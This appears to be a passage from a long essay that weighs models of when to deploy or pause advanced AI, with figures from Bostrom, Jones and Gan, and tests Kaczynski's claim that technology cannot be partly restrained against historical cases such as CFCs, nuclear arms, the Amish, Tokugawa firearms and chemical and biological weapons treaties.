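If research removes 20 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch once the risk falls to about 10 per cent. Those who start with a 50 per cent risk should wait a little over seven years, and those who start with a 20 per cent risk should wait about three. If the risk is already 5 per cent, they should launch at once.

Slow progress on safety can be a reason to launch AI sooner. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, people should launch as soon as the risk is below 69 per cent, because they would die of other causes faster than AI became safer. If research removes none of the risk, the choice is again between launching immediately, which is better if the risk is below 97 per cent, and never launching.

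Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can test the finished system. If it does, he thinks people should often develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it fully, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The results depend heavily on whose lives count. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that he had meant to cover future generations too, and that anyone looking for the best date overall would need to consider other factors. When the paper was discussed on LessWrong, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away "almost all moral and practical problems". The reply was that concern for people now alive could still be one part of a fuller view. That seems fair, but it means that the 97 per cent figure does not show that people ought to accept that much risk.

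Counting future people doesn't always favour caution, though. When Jones gave the future more weight and kept *γ* at 2, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption fell from 7 to 3 per cent. But when he also assumed that AI would halve the death rate, the risk worth taking rose to 91 per cent, because so many later generations would live longer too.

### What a twelve-month pause would do

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, worked out the effects of a pause during a short period in which AI speeds up its own development. At the start of this period, a lab's AI has just become able to do all software engineering. At full speed, the lab would take 18 months to develop AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The lab uses half its compute to make AI more capable, 45 per cent to serve customers and 5 per cent for safety research, and its total compute doubles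 every six months.

Gan took the 18-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI in that time. Many researchers think the danger is much lower, and Gan describes the figures as judgments, not estimates.

Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates the danger of running the current AI, called state hazard, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, called step hazard. If *H* is the sum of the monthly hazards, the chance of catastrophe is

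1 − e^(−*H*)

so a 75 per cent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

In one calculation, Gan assumed that safety research achieves nothing. A pause would then seem harmful, since the lab would run a dangerous AI for longer and learn nothing from the delay. Yet a 12-month pause at the very start reduces the risk:

| Effect of the pause | Change in *H* |
|---|---|
| Danger added while waiting (12 months at 0.00235) | +0.0282 |
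| Danger avoided after development resumes | −0.201 |
| Total | −0.173 |

The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent because of compute overhang, the extra computing power that builds up while developers are not using it to advance AI. The lab's compute quadruples during the 12-month pause, so in Gan's model the lab resumes research at twice its old pace. It then finishes in about 11 months of development instead of 18, and spends less time running each of the more dangerous systems along the way.

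A later pause prevents about as much risk but adds more, because the lab has to keep running a more dangerous AI while it waits. The two effects are equal for a pause that begins at month 12.8, when the state hazard is roughly seven times its starting level. A pause that begins after that raises the overall risk.

People usually mention compute overhang as an argument against pausing. Bostrom, for example, warns that AI might advance explosively when a pause ends, and that this could be riskier than steady progress. Gan's result depends on the assumption that a step forward is equally dangerous at any speed. If taking a step twice as fast made it twice as dangerous, and Gan's other numbers stayed the same, the early pause would add about 0.29 to *H* through riskier steps, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to nearly 78 per cent. So the same overhang could make a pause helpful or harmful,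 depending on how dangerous it is to rush.

Unlike a pause, a permanent slowdown makes the lab move more slowly through every stage, including the most dangerous ones at the end. If safety research achieves nothing and the lab cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its compute, development ends a year later and the risk rises by 5.4 points.

These effects are small compared with what productive safety research could do. In Gan's main scenario, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. If the lab pauses at the start for 12 months, moves its research compute to safety, and then continues at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 per cent. A short pause is worth making if

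(share of later danger removed per month) × (danger still ahead) > (danger of waiting for a month)

At the start, ordinary safety research makes the left side about 0.12 and the right side about 0.002. By month 16 the right side is larger, because the lab's AI has become very dangerous and there is little time left for new knowledge to help.

Gan chose the 8.3 per cent to match one of the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Nobody has measured the real figure, so a regulator would have to write rules before knowing it. Gan therefore asked when a regulator could promise both that the monthly hazard would stay below about 5 per cent and that no stage of development would arrive more than a year late.

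Without protection, the final AI's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If the lab devotes all its compute to this research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The lab has 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumed.

Gan also found a plan that works if research is at least 0.69 times as productive. The lab spends the first year entirely on safety and then develops AI at its original pace. Because its compute has quadrupled, it needs only an eighth of the total for this instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety. Using the overhang for safety instead of speed also avoids the danger of a rush. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent. However, customers get nothing for 30 months and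 lose 13 per cent of the value they would have had over five years.

### When the best answer is all or nothing

Gan calculates that either no pause or the longest one allowed is always at least as good as any length in between, at least if the lab later develops AI at its original pace. Each month of safety research makes the next month of waiting less dangerous, so if a pause is worth starting, it is also worth extending. Gan sets the maximum at 12 months to represent the lead over a rival.

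The best starting date can still fall in the middle. Suppose that, as AI improves, safety research becomes three times as productive, while half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end. The best time to begin is then a little after month nine. Starting much earlier would waste effort on knowledge that goes out of date, and starting much later would leave too little danger to prevent.

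Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to cover pauses, but the program used to find the best pause returned answers that were better than similar options, not the best overall. A correction in August 2025 found that pausing is worthwhile in some cases.

Kaczynski's claim that there are only two choices is about what people can do, so an extreme answer about what they should do would not support it. If the hazard rate were 2 per cent, the people in Jones's model should not run AI at all, but they might still be able to run it for five years.

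### Who would make the choice

Jones deliberately set aside the question of how people could stop AI. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* assumed that society could decide collectively about AI, and added, "a big if!" Gan assumed that the lab would obey the rules. These assumptions leave Kaczynski's objection unanswered.

Acemoglu and Lensman came closer to his objection by considering firms that act in their own interest. In their example, a social media company may profit from disinformation made with AI, while the damage to democracy falls on everyone else. Firms that do not bear all the damage will not adopt AI at the best pace for society. A single rule for every industry would help but would generally not be enough. Acemoglu and Lensman still assumed that the government could enforce its rules.

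The people who control AI may also want something different from what a planner would. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even higher risks. He warned that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the danger, because such people could respond by launching AI sooner.

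Bostrom admits that he treated the date of superintelligence as if someone could choose it, and that nobody has that much control. But he points out that governments still affect the pace of AI when they restrict exports of computer chips, tax data centres or make it harder to dismiss workers, often for other reasons. Someone deciding on such a measure would want to know whether a delay makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Gan's results suggest that this depends on when the delay comes, what researchers do with the time, and how fast development resumes afterwards.

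## What history shows about restraining a technology part-way

Jones and Gan assumed that somebody could hold AI to a chosen speed or stopping point. The history of other technologies gives some evidence on whether people can do that, and Kaczynski thought it suggested they can't. In March 2005, he challenged Skrbina and his colleague to name one society that had solved problems like ours through reform. He listed about eighteen such problems, from nuclear waste to propaganda, and wrote that any one of them would take "a long and difficult struggle". His list included the loss of the ozone layer, which was an odd choice because rich countries had almost stopped making the main chemicals responsible by 1996.

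### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift upwards and destroy the ozone. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, in which rich countries promised only to halve their use of CFCs, though they soon promised deeper cuts.

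| Agreement | Limits on CFCs in rich countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, cut of 20% in 1993 and 50% in 1998 |
| London, 1990 | Cut of 50% in 1995 and 85% in 1997, none from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Cut of 75% in 1994, none from 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and rich countries paid into a fund that covered much of their cost of switching. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. Every country eventually joined.

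According to the magazine Geographical, countries have now phased out more than 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Those already in the air take decades to break down, so the ozone layer is recovering slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment's forecast that, if present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

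The size of the ozone hole in any one year depends heavily on the weather. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. NOAA (2026) reports that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because a strong ring of wind around the pole trapped cold air. The report still predicts that the ozone layer will recover later this century. It estimates that the 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles, could have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals as it did in 2000.

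The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, put the true figure at about 3.6 per cent and found that this use is growing. They calculated that these emissions could delay ozone recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. Scientists had already pushed back one forecast, from 2049 to 2066, for when ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine will fall to their earlier level. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* attributes the change partly to leaks like these and partly to better calculations.

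There has been cheating too. In 2018 researchers found that someone was again making a banned CFC. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. That success depended on measuring stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

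So the limit has weakened in places, much as Kaczynski would have predicted. But he also thought that a small change to a long-term trend soon fades, and in this case a promise to halve CFCs became a ban within five years. The evidence better supports his complaint that people act too late. Thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty, and the Antarctic ozone hole will have lasted about eighty years by the time it closes.

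The replacements provide a test of a middle level. Many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In Kigali in 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs by 80 to 85 per cent over about three decades and keep the rest. WMO counts 164 parties to that amendment and expects it to prevent up to half a degree of warming by 2100. Most of the cuts are still to come, so it is too early to say whether countries will stop at the agreed level. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that countries are also still removing an intermediate group of substitutes.

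Giving up CFCs was cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the first controls would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $3 trillion in benefits over several generations, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If this reform suited the system, as Kaczynski could argue, he should have expected it to succeed.

The cost was low partly because the threat of regulation helped to produce substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when regulation looked likely.

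### Kaczynski's star exhibit

Kaczynski relied more on nuclear weapons. He argued that they should be the easiest problem to reform away, since anyone can see the danger and, in his view, they bring no benefits to set against it. Yet he saw "almost no progress" towards eliminating them. These are rounded estimates of the number of warheads in the world, including retired ones that nobody has dismantled yet:

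| Year | Warheads | Change since the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 70,000 | |
| 2005 | 27,000 | −61% |
| 2026 | 12,000 | −83% |

When Kaczynski wrote his letter, governments had already removed about three-fifths of the weapons. He was right that they had not come close to abolishing them. But anyone who says there is no middle ground between continuing and halting has to explain why governments cut the stockpile to 27,000, as well as why they did not eliminate it.

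The cuts in American and Russian nuclear arsenals can be explained as each side giving up weapons it no longer wanted. The Cold War had ended, both sides had far more warheads than targets, and more accurate missiles let them do the same damage with fewer. The danger has also fallen less than the number of warheads has, because a few hundred are enough to destroy a large country. Still, fewer weapons in fewer places give less opportunity for theft and accident, and governments did negotiate many of the cuts and inspect each other's bases to check them.

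The decline may be over. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China, which never accepted a limit, roughly doubled its arsenal between 2020 and 2025, to about 600 warheads. The world total has kept falling mainly because the United States and Russia are still dismantling old weapons. The treaty's expiry fits Kaczynski's expectation that barriers to technology eventually give way, although limits of one kind or another had lasted for most of half a century.

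The small number of nuclear states is more surprising. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that the United States might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Today there are nine, the same nine that Kaczynski named in 2005. He thought Iran would probably join them within a few years, but twenty years later it had not tested a bomb. Iran's enemies had sabotaged its equipment, killed its scientists and, in 2025, bombed its nuclear sites, so this was not a success for gentle reform.

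Most other countries needed less persuasion to forgo nuclear weapons. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on law and AI, counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered. Ten states have built their own bomb, including South Africa, which dismantled its six. So roughly seven in ten of the states that considered a bomb never built one. Several, such as West Germany and South Korea, had an American promise of protection as a substitute. Others found the project too expensive or feared their neighbours' reaction. A government that gives up a bomb for these reasons is still responding to competition, but competition no longer pushes it towards the weapon.

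### Half a success on climate

Global warming was also on the 2005 list, and its record is much closer to what Kaczynski expected. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are about two-thirds higher than in 1990, when governments were starting to negotiate. As he said, the gas already in the air will warm the planet for centuries.

Policy has changed the forecast, however. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, the UN Environment Programme expected warming of 3 to 3.5 degrees by 2100. Its 2025 estimate, for policies then in force, was 2.8 degrees. Britain has more than halved its own emissions since 1990, partly by importing goods it used to make, and it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere helped make solar panels so cheap that countries now install them to save money.

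This has influenced the direction of technology but not its level, since the world uses more energy than ever. It also came late and has so far done too little. A critic of Kaczynski can point to the warming that people may have prevented, about half a degree, but 2.8 degrees remain, which Kaczynski could have cited in reply.

### The Amish

While the limits on CFCs and warheads each apply to one kind of technology, the Amish, a Christian group living mostly in the United States, decide what limits to place on nearly everything they own. Each local church, usually of 20 to 40 families, has its own rules, the *Ordnung*, which members review twice a year before communion.

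A new device normally enters an Amish community when somebody tries it. Neighbours see how it affects family life and the church. If the leaders are worried, they may ask the owner to put it away while people discuss it. The church may then allow it, forbid it or allow it on conditions, and members are expected to reach broad agreement before they take communion together. The Amish therefore try to learn what a device does to them before they depend on it, whereas Winner wanted people to learn this by unplugging devices they already used.

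The sociologist Donald Kraybill described Amish limits on technology in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989). In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, church members may ride in cars but not own them, because owners could easily live far apart. Many families share a telephone in a shed instead of having one in the house. In the 1960s, dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk tanks. The bishops let farmers cool the milk with diesel engines, but they would not accept power from the public grid or let the dairies collect milk on Sundays.

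A group can evidently refuse a good deal of technological power and still grow. The Amish numbered about 6,000 in 1900 and more than 400,000 in 2024, and their population doubles about every twenty years. They have large families, and about 85 per cent of their children choose to join the church. They are among the most successful groups in America in what Kaczynski describes as a contest to survive and spread.

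The Amish's ability to limit technology depends partly on the country around them. They use hospitals, hire drivers and sell furniture to people with cars. They cool their milk with diesel engines that nobody would make if everyone lived as they do. They refuse military service, but the United States still defends them. Congress excused them from Social Security in 1965, and the Supreme Court excused their teenagers from high school in 1972.

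The Amish control how quickly they adopt new devices and which uses they allow, and their level of technology changes over time. Many churches now permit solar panels, and some builders carry mobile phones. This is good evidence that a community can control technology this way for more than a century, but poor evidence that a country with armed rivals could.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan had armed rivals, at least distant ones, and is usually said to have given up a decisive weapon. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them quickly, and by the end of the century warlords were fighting battles with thousands of them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword.

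In Perrin's account, the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who took power in 1603, restricted guns by licensing gunsmiths. From 1607 gunsmiths had to work in one town and get permission for every order. The government approved few orders except its own, and over the following decades many smiths turned to other work. Perrin thought the warrior class resented a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman from a distance. The islands were also hard to invade, so the rulers could act on that dislike. He stressed that Japan went on improving its farming, waterworks and commerce, and concluded that people can go back in one technology while they advance in others.

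Historians of Japan were unconvinced. Conrad Totman objected soon after the book came out that the long Tokugawa peace explained most of the decline. David Howell later showed, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against wild boar and deer. Officials registered and licensed these guns, and villagers probably owned more guns than samurai did. The shogun's armies also kept muskets but seldom fired them in battle, because there were hardly any battles for two centuries after a rebellion in 1638.

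Perrin's critics have the better evidence. The authorities licensed and registered guns rather than abolishing them, and they distinguished between guns for scaring boar and guns for arming a rebellion. This arrangement lasted over two hundred years, and it is closer to graded governance than the one Perrin describes.

The conditions were unusual. One government ruled the country, made the regional lords leave their families in the capital as virtual hostages, and kept nearly all foreigners out. Limiting guns took a good deal of social control, although the shoguns wanted that control for its own sake. American warships arrived in 1853 with far better artillery, and Japanese rulers began to buy and copy modern weapons within a few years. Kaczynski's account fits this case very well on the importance of outside competition.

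### Two biological technologies and a fast aeroplane

Most technological societies have banned changes to an embryo's genes that its descendants would inherit, the kind of genetic engineering Kaczynski feared most. He had predicted that no such society would ban human genetic engineering. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an embryo altered in this way, though five of the 75 had possible exceptions. No country expressly permitted it.

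In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has openly repeated the experiment since, but several American start-ups raised money in 2025 to work towards it.

So far, people have had to give up little under the ban. Editing embryos is still risky, and parents who carry a genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by having a clinic test several embryos and implant a healthy one. The ban will be seriously tested if editing becomes safe and can do something parents want that embryo testing cannot, such as making a child much less likely to get heart disease. Nothing has yet shown that Kaczynski was wrong to expect such a ban to fail.

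With mirror life, people stopped even earlier. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, so that it could infect people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They thought nobody could build one for at least a decade, and they asked researchers not to attempt it and funders not to pay for the work. Some of the 38 had hoped to make mirror cells themselves.

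Kaczynski complained in 2005 that nothing was being done to restrain biotechnicians and that a disaster would come before anyone acted. With mirror cells, the people who knew most about the work raised the alarm before the danger existed. But they gave up little, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without making a living cell. Their warning also isn't binding, so one determined laboratory could ignore it.

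Supersonic flight is the opposite case, a restriction that lasted a long time and then gave way. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, because sonic booms rattled windows and woke people up. Illich wanted a speed limit of this kind, but at 15 miles an hour rather than well over 600. Supersonic flight was still allowed over the sea, and Concorde crossed the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003.

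In January 2025 a small company flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground. That June President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to replace its restriction on supersonic flight over land with a noise limit. Kaczynski could fairly cite this as a restriction that ended once engineers and investors had outlasted its defenders. But it held for 52 years, and the people who wanted it cared about the noise. If the new limit lets them sleep, they will still have most of what the restriction was meant to give them.

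### Surveys of technologies that people gave up

A few cases prove little, because anyone can pick them to suit an argument. Two surveys have tried to be more systematic. In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. This excludes technologies dropped for being useless or too expensive.

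*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from the three cases the group has studied closely so far. It relies heavily on research by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and campaigners, who prevented experiments |
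| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars, in some countries tens of billions, and thousands of lives a year | Voters and regulators |
| Infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines faster | Trillions of dollars and many lives | Medical ethics boards |

Korzekwa concluded that social norms can be a strong deterrent, especially when regulators back them. A drug company that broke the rules on human trials would risk far more than a fine. Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on studying how to cool the planet, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

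Limits on use also slow development. Builders normally learn to make a thing more cheaply as they make more of it, and this seems to have happened with nuclear power stations until about 1970. Then rules and protests reduced the number of new stations, so builders learned less, costs stayed high, and fewer people wanted to build. A limit can therefore become easier to keep over time, whereas Kaczynski predicted that limits would erode.

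Two of the three cases also show that restraint can be a mistake. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety rules is badly misguided, and coal smoke has killed many people who would have lived if nuclear power had replaced coal. People's ability to stop a technology doesn't show that they stop the right ones. Regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to refuse too much.

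Korzekwa mainly doubts that those who held back were strongly tempted. If a vaccine arrives a month earlier, society gains enormously, but the company that makes it may gain very little. A firm that passes up a trillion dollars in benefits to other people has not resisted much temptation. Korzekwa also points out that most past technologies became more dangerous in proportion to how much people built, so a regime that stopped most reactors prevented most of the danger. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, stopping most of them would not be enough.

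Maas searched much more widely and lists about 160 candidates for delay, restraint or abandonment, though Maas says many need further work. They include a nuclear-powered aeroplane, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the physicist Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas found that officials often stopped for ordinary reasons, such as cost or a quarrel between departments. They seemed to act from real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

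Some of Maas's examples don't hold up. He includes a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, which is a stronger claim than Perrin made. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol engines were more manly. Some drivers probably did, but petrol cars also went further and were quicker to refuel.

### How much the cases can show

A list of abandoned technologies has the opposite fault to Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue of inventions. It is compiled by looking for restraint, so its 160 cases mean little unless we know how often people considered restraint and went ahead anyway. But Maas makes a fair point that unbuilt machines leave few traces. Historians notice the weapons that armies used and miss the proposals that were dropped.

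One way to avoid this problem is to choose the group first and then count every case in it. The nuclear programmes come close to such a group, and about seven in ten ended without a bomb. But they involve only one technology, which is extremely expensive and needs rare materials.

The cases also have something in common that weakens them.

| Limit | What made it easier to accept |
|---|---|
| End of CFCs | Substitutes that cost little more |
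| Fewer warheads | The end of the Cold War, and far more weapons than targets |
| Fewer nuclear states | Protection by an ally, and the cost of a bomb |
| Guns in Japan | Peace at home and no nearby invader |
| No edited babies | Embryo testing, and doubts about safety |
| No mirror bacteria | No product that needs them yet |
| No supersonic flight over land | High fuel costs and few passengers who could pay |

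This history does not contradict Mechanize's founders, but it contains very few tests of their claim, because few of these technologies offered a quick, overwhelming advantage with no good substitute. Nuclear weapons came closest, and people limited their number and spread but never eliminated them.

But governments brought about several of the favorable circumstances in the right-hand column. The United States offered its allies protection partly so that they would not build bombs, and the prospect of regulation revived DuPont's research. People who want to limit a technology can often reduce the temptation to pursue it, as well as make rules against it.

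### Why systems resist change in both directions

The economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996) argues in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that a technological system is much harder to change than a single technology, especially when its parts depend heavily on each other. Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs without changing kitchens, the power supply or customers' habits, whereas oil is tied to engines, pipelines, steelworks and whole towns. This agrees with what Kaczynski wrote about interdependence, and it helps explain why efforts to protect the ozone layer succeeded while efforts to limit climate change have only partly succeeded.

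Mokyr, however, was mainly interested in how a tightly connected system also resists new parts that do not fit it. Supersonic airliners, for example, were poorly suited to existing airports and fuel prices, and they disturbed people sleeping under the flight path. Interdependence therefore makes old technologies harder to remove and new ones easier to keep out, which is one more reason why limits are easier to impose early on.

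Mokyr also thinks that resistance to new technology is usually rational, because nearly every new technique makes somebody worse off. Whether a society adopts it then depends on who decides. He describes this with a formula:

*G* = *αG*ₘ + *βG*ₐ + (1 − *α* − *β*)*G*ᵥ

Here *α* is the share of such decisions that a society leaves to the market, *β* is the share it gives to an authority such as a parliament, court or dictator, and it puts the rest to a vote. Suppose a machine would bring 30 people £1,000 each and cost 70 others £200 each. The total gain is £30,000 and the total loss is £14,000. A market will probably adopt the machine, because buyers and owners do not need the losers' consent. A referendum will probably reject it by 70 votes to 30, and an authority could decide either way.

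This complicates Kaczynski's claim that nobody steers technology. People chose to leave the decision to the market, even though nobody chose the result, and sometimes they choose otherwise. Mokyr notes that they are especially likely to do so when they are unsure about dangers to health and safety. Kaczynski would have replied that a country which lets the 70 losers decide will fall behind one that does not. Mokyr gives that reply some support elsewhere, arguing that rivalry among European states made it hard for opponents of new technology to win for long.

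### Which of Kaczynski's claims survive

The problems of technology can sometimes be solved one at a time. CFCs were removed from an industrial economy with little economic disruption. This is harder when a great deal depends on the harmful technology, as with fossil fuels, but even there it has proved expensive and slow rather than futile.

The record also refutes the statement that people cannot moderate the effects of technology "to any substantial degree". The ozone layer is healing across the whole planet, and there are nine nuclear powers instead of twenty-five, both of which are substantial effects. The claim that the only choices are continuing and halting also fails for a single technology, because governments have kept warheads, guns and aircraft speeds between zero and the maximum possible, in some cases for longer than most people live.

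The ozone talks count against his view that nobody could apply a conclusion about the right level. Scientists estimated how far emissions had to fall, and governments changed the targets to match, without needing an optimum for technology as a whole.

These cases do little to weaken Kaczynski's claim about technology as a whole. Total technical capability grew faster than ever while people were limiting these few technologies, and no country exposed to serious rivals has chosen to hold its own capability constant. The Amish have come closest, but others protect them, and Tokugawa Japan lost its freedom to choose when foreign warships arrived. Kaczynski's argument from competition also holds for any technology that gives a quick and decisive advantage and has no substitute. Even then, people can limit how many weapons exist and who has them, as they have with nuclear weapons, but no state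 that depended on nuclear weapons for its security has given them all up while its enemies kept theirs.

Nobody has met his 2005 challenge either. Of the eighteen or so problems on his list, people have largely solved one, greatly reduced another and slowed a third. Surveillance, propaganda and the power of large organisations have, if anything, grown. This record is poor evidence that people can solve every problem in time, but much better evidence for the modest claim by Skrbina's colleague that people sometimes restrict a technology when it becomes necessary.

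## Whether a total ban is easier to keep than a partial limit

Partial limits are possible, but they may be so hard to agree on and defend that only complete bans last. This version of the claim that we can only continue or halt doesn't depend on a theory of history, and it applies to single technologies, where Kaczynski's own version is weakest.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how enemies who barely talk can still observe limits. Each wants to stop where it expects the other to stop, and each knows that the other is guessing too. They need a focal point, an outcome that both can settle on because it stands out. His example was poison gas, which the main European armies did not use against each other in the Second World War. A rule that allowed "some gas" would have raised questions about how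 much, where and in what circumstances. A rule that allowed gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, might even have been fairer, but "no gas" was the rule that each side could expect the other to think of.

A limit in the middle of a scale is also hard to defend once somebody has moved it. Schelling wrote that a bargainer who demands 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold firm there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. The weak neighbour in Kaczynski's story, who gives up his land piece by piece, has the same problem.

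Schelling's argument favours clear lines, and zero is only one of them. Both sides in the Korean War kept fighting, but largely inside Korea and without nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but went on testing underground. Schelling distrusted limits that differ from the alternatives only in degree, such as 150 instead of 160. But he was writing mainly about limits that nobody negotiates openly. Diplomats can write 150 into a treaty, although he thought focal points influence them too.

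### One shell too many

Suppose two countries under a treaty inspect each other for nerve-gas shells, and a search has a 90% chance of finding any given shell. One country keeps one more shell than the treaty allows.

If the limit is zero, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of finding the shell, and it is all the proof they need. If the limit is 100, the country has 101 shells, and the inspectors can prove a violation only by finding every one:

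0.9¹⁰¹ = about 1 in 42,000

Even if the country keeps 110, they have only about one chance in three of finding more than 100.

The countries can largely solve this problem by putting a numbered tag on each permitted shell. One untagged shell then proves a violation, and the chance of finding it is again 90 per cent. New START similarly used identifying numbers for missiles and bombers. But inspectors have to get close enough to read the tags, which a country may not want.

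A violation is easier to recognise under a ban, but it can also do more harm. If neither country has nuclear weapons, one that secretly builds ten can threaten the other without fear of nuclear retaliation. If each has 100, another ten matter much less. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

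Schelling made a similar calculation for missiles. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate, and each missile fired at its force has an even chance of destroying one. In the last column, the attacker already has as many missiles as the treaty allows.

| Missiles each side may keep | Missiles an attacker must fire to leave fewer than 100 | Extra missiles the attacker must hide |
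|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over 200 | a few |
| 400 | just over 800 | just over 400 |
| 800 | just over 2,400 | just over 1,600 |

Countries would therefore find it harder to profit from cheating on a high limit. Schelling called this argument greatly simplified, and larger arsenals would do more damage if war came anyway. But it is a good reason not to assume the lowest limit is the easiest to keep.

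### A clear ban that nobody could check

The history of gas mostly supports Schelling. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. Germany then released gas from canisters in the First World War. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) blames this loophole on the ban's narrow wording. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned all use of gas in war, and it largely held on the battlefields of the Second World War, though Japan used gas in China. Fear of retaliation helped, since Britain, France and the Soviet Union had declared that the protocol would stop binding them if an enemy broke it.

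The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 banned possession as well and provided for inspections. By 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, although Syria had used gas again after joining. Even this ban includes a numerical limit, because each member may keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as medicine and research into protection. The 2008 ban on cluster bombs likewise exempts some weapons that contain fewer than ten small bombs. Scharre and Lamberth think a simple headline rule makes such treaties stronger, while the definitions contain the exceptions that governments insisted on.

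The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is about as simple as "no gas", yet the Soviet Union broke it. Leitenberg (2014) reports in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve factories could have made thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Britain's draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections, but the two superpowers removed them. Western governments suspected violations, but they got their best evidence only in October 1989, when the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain.

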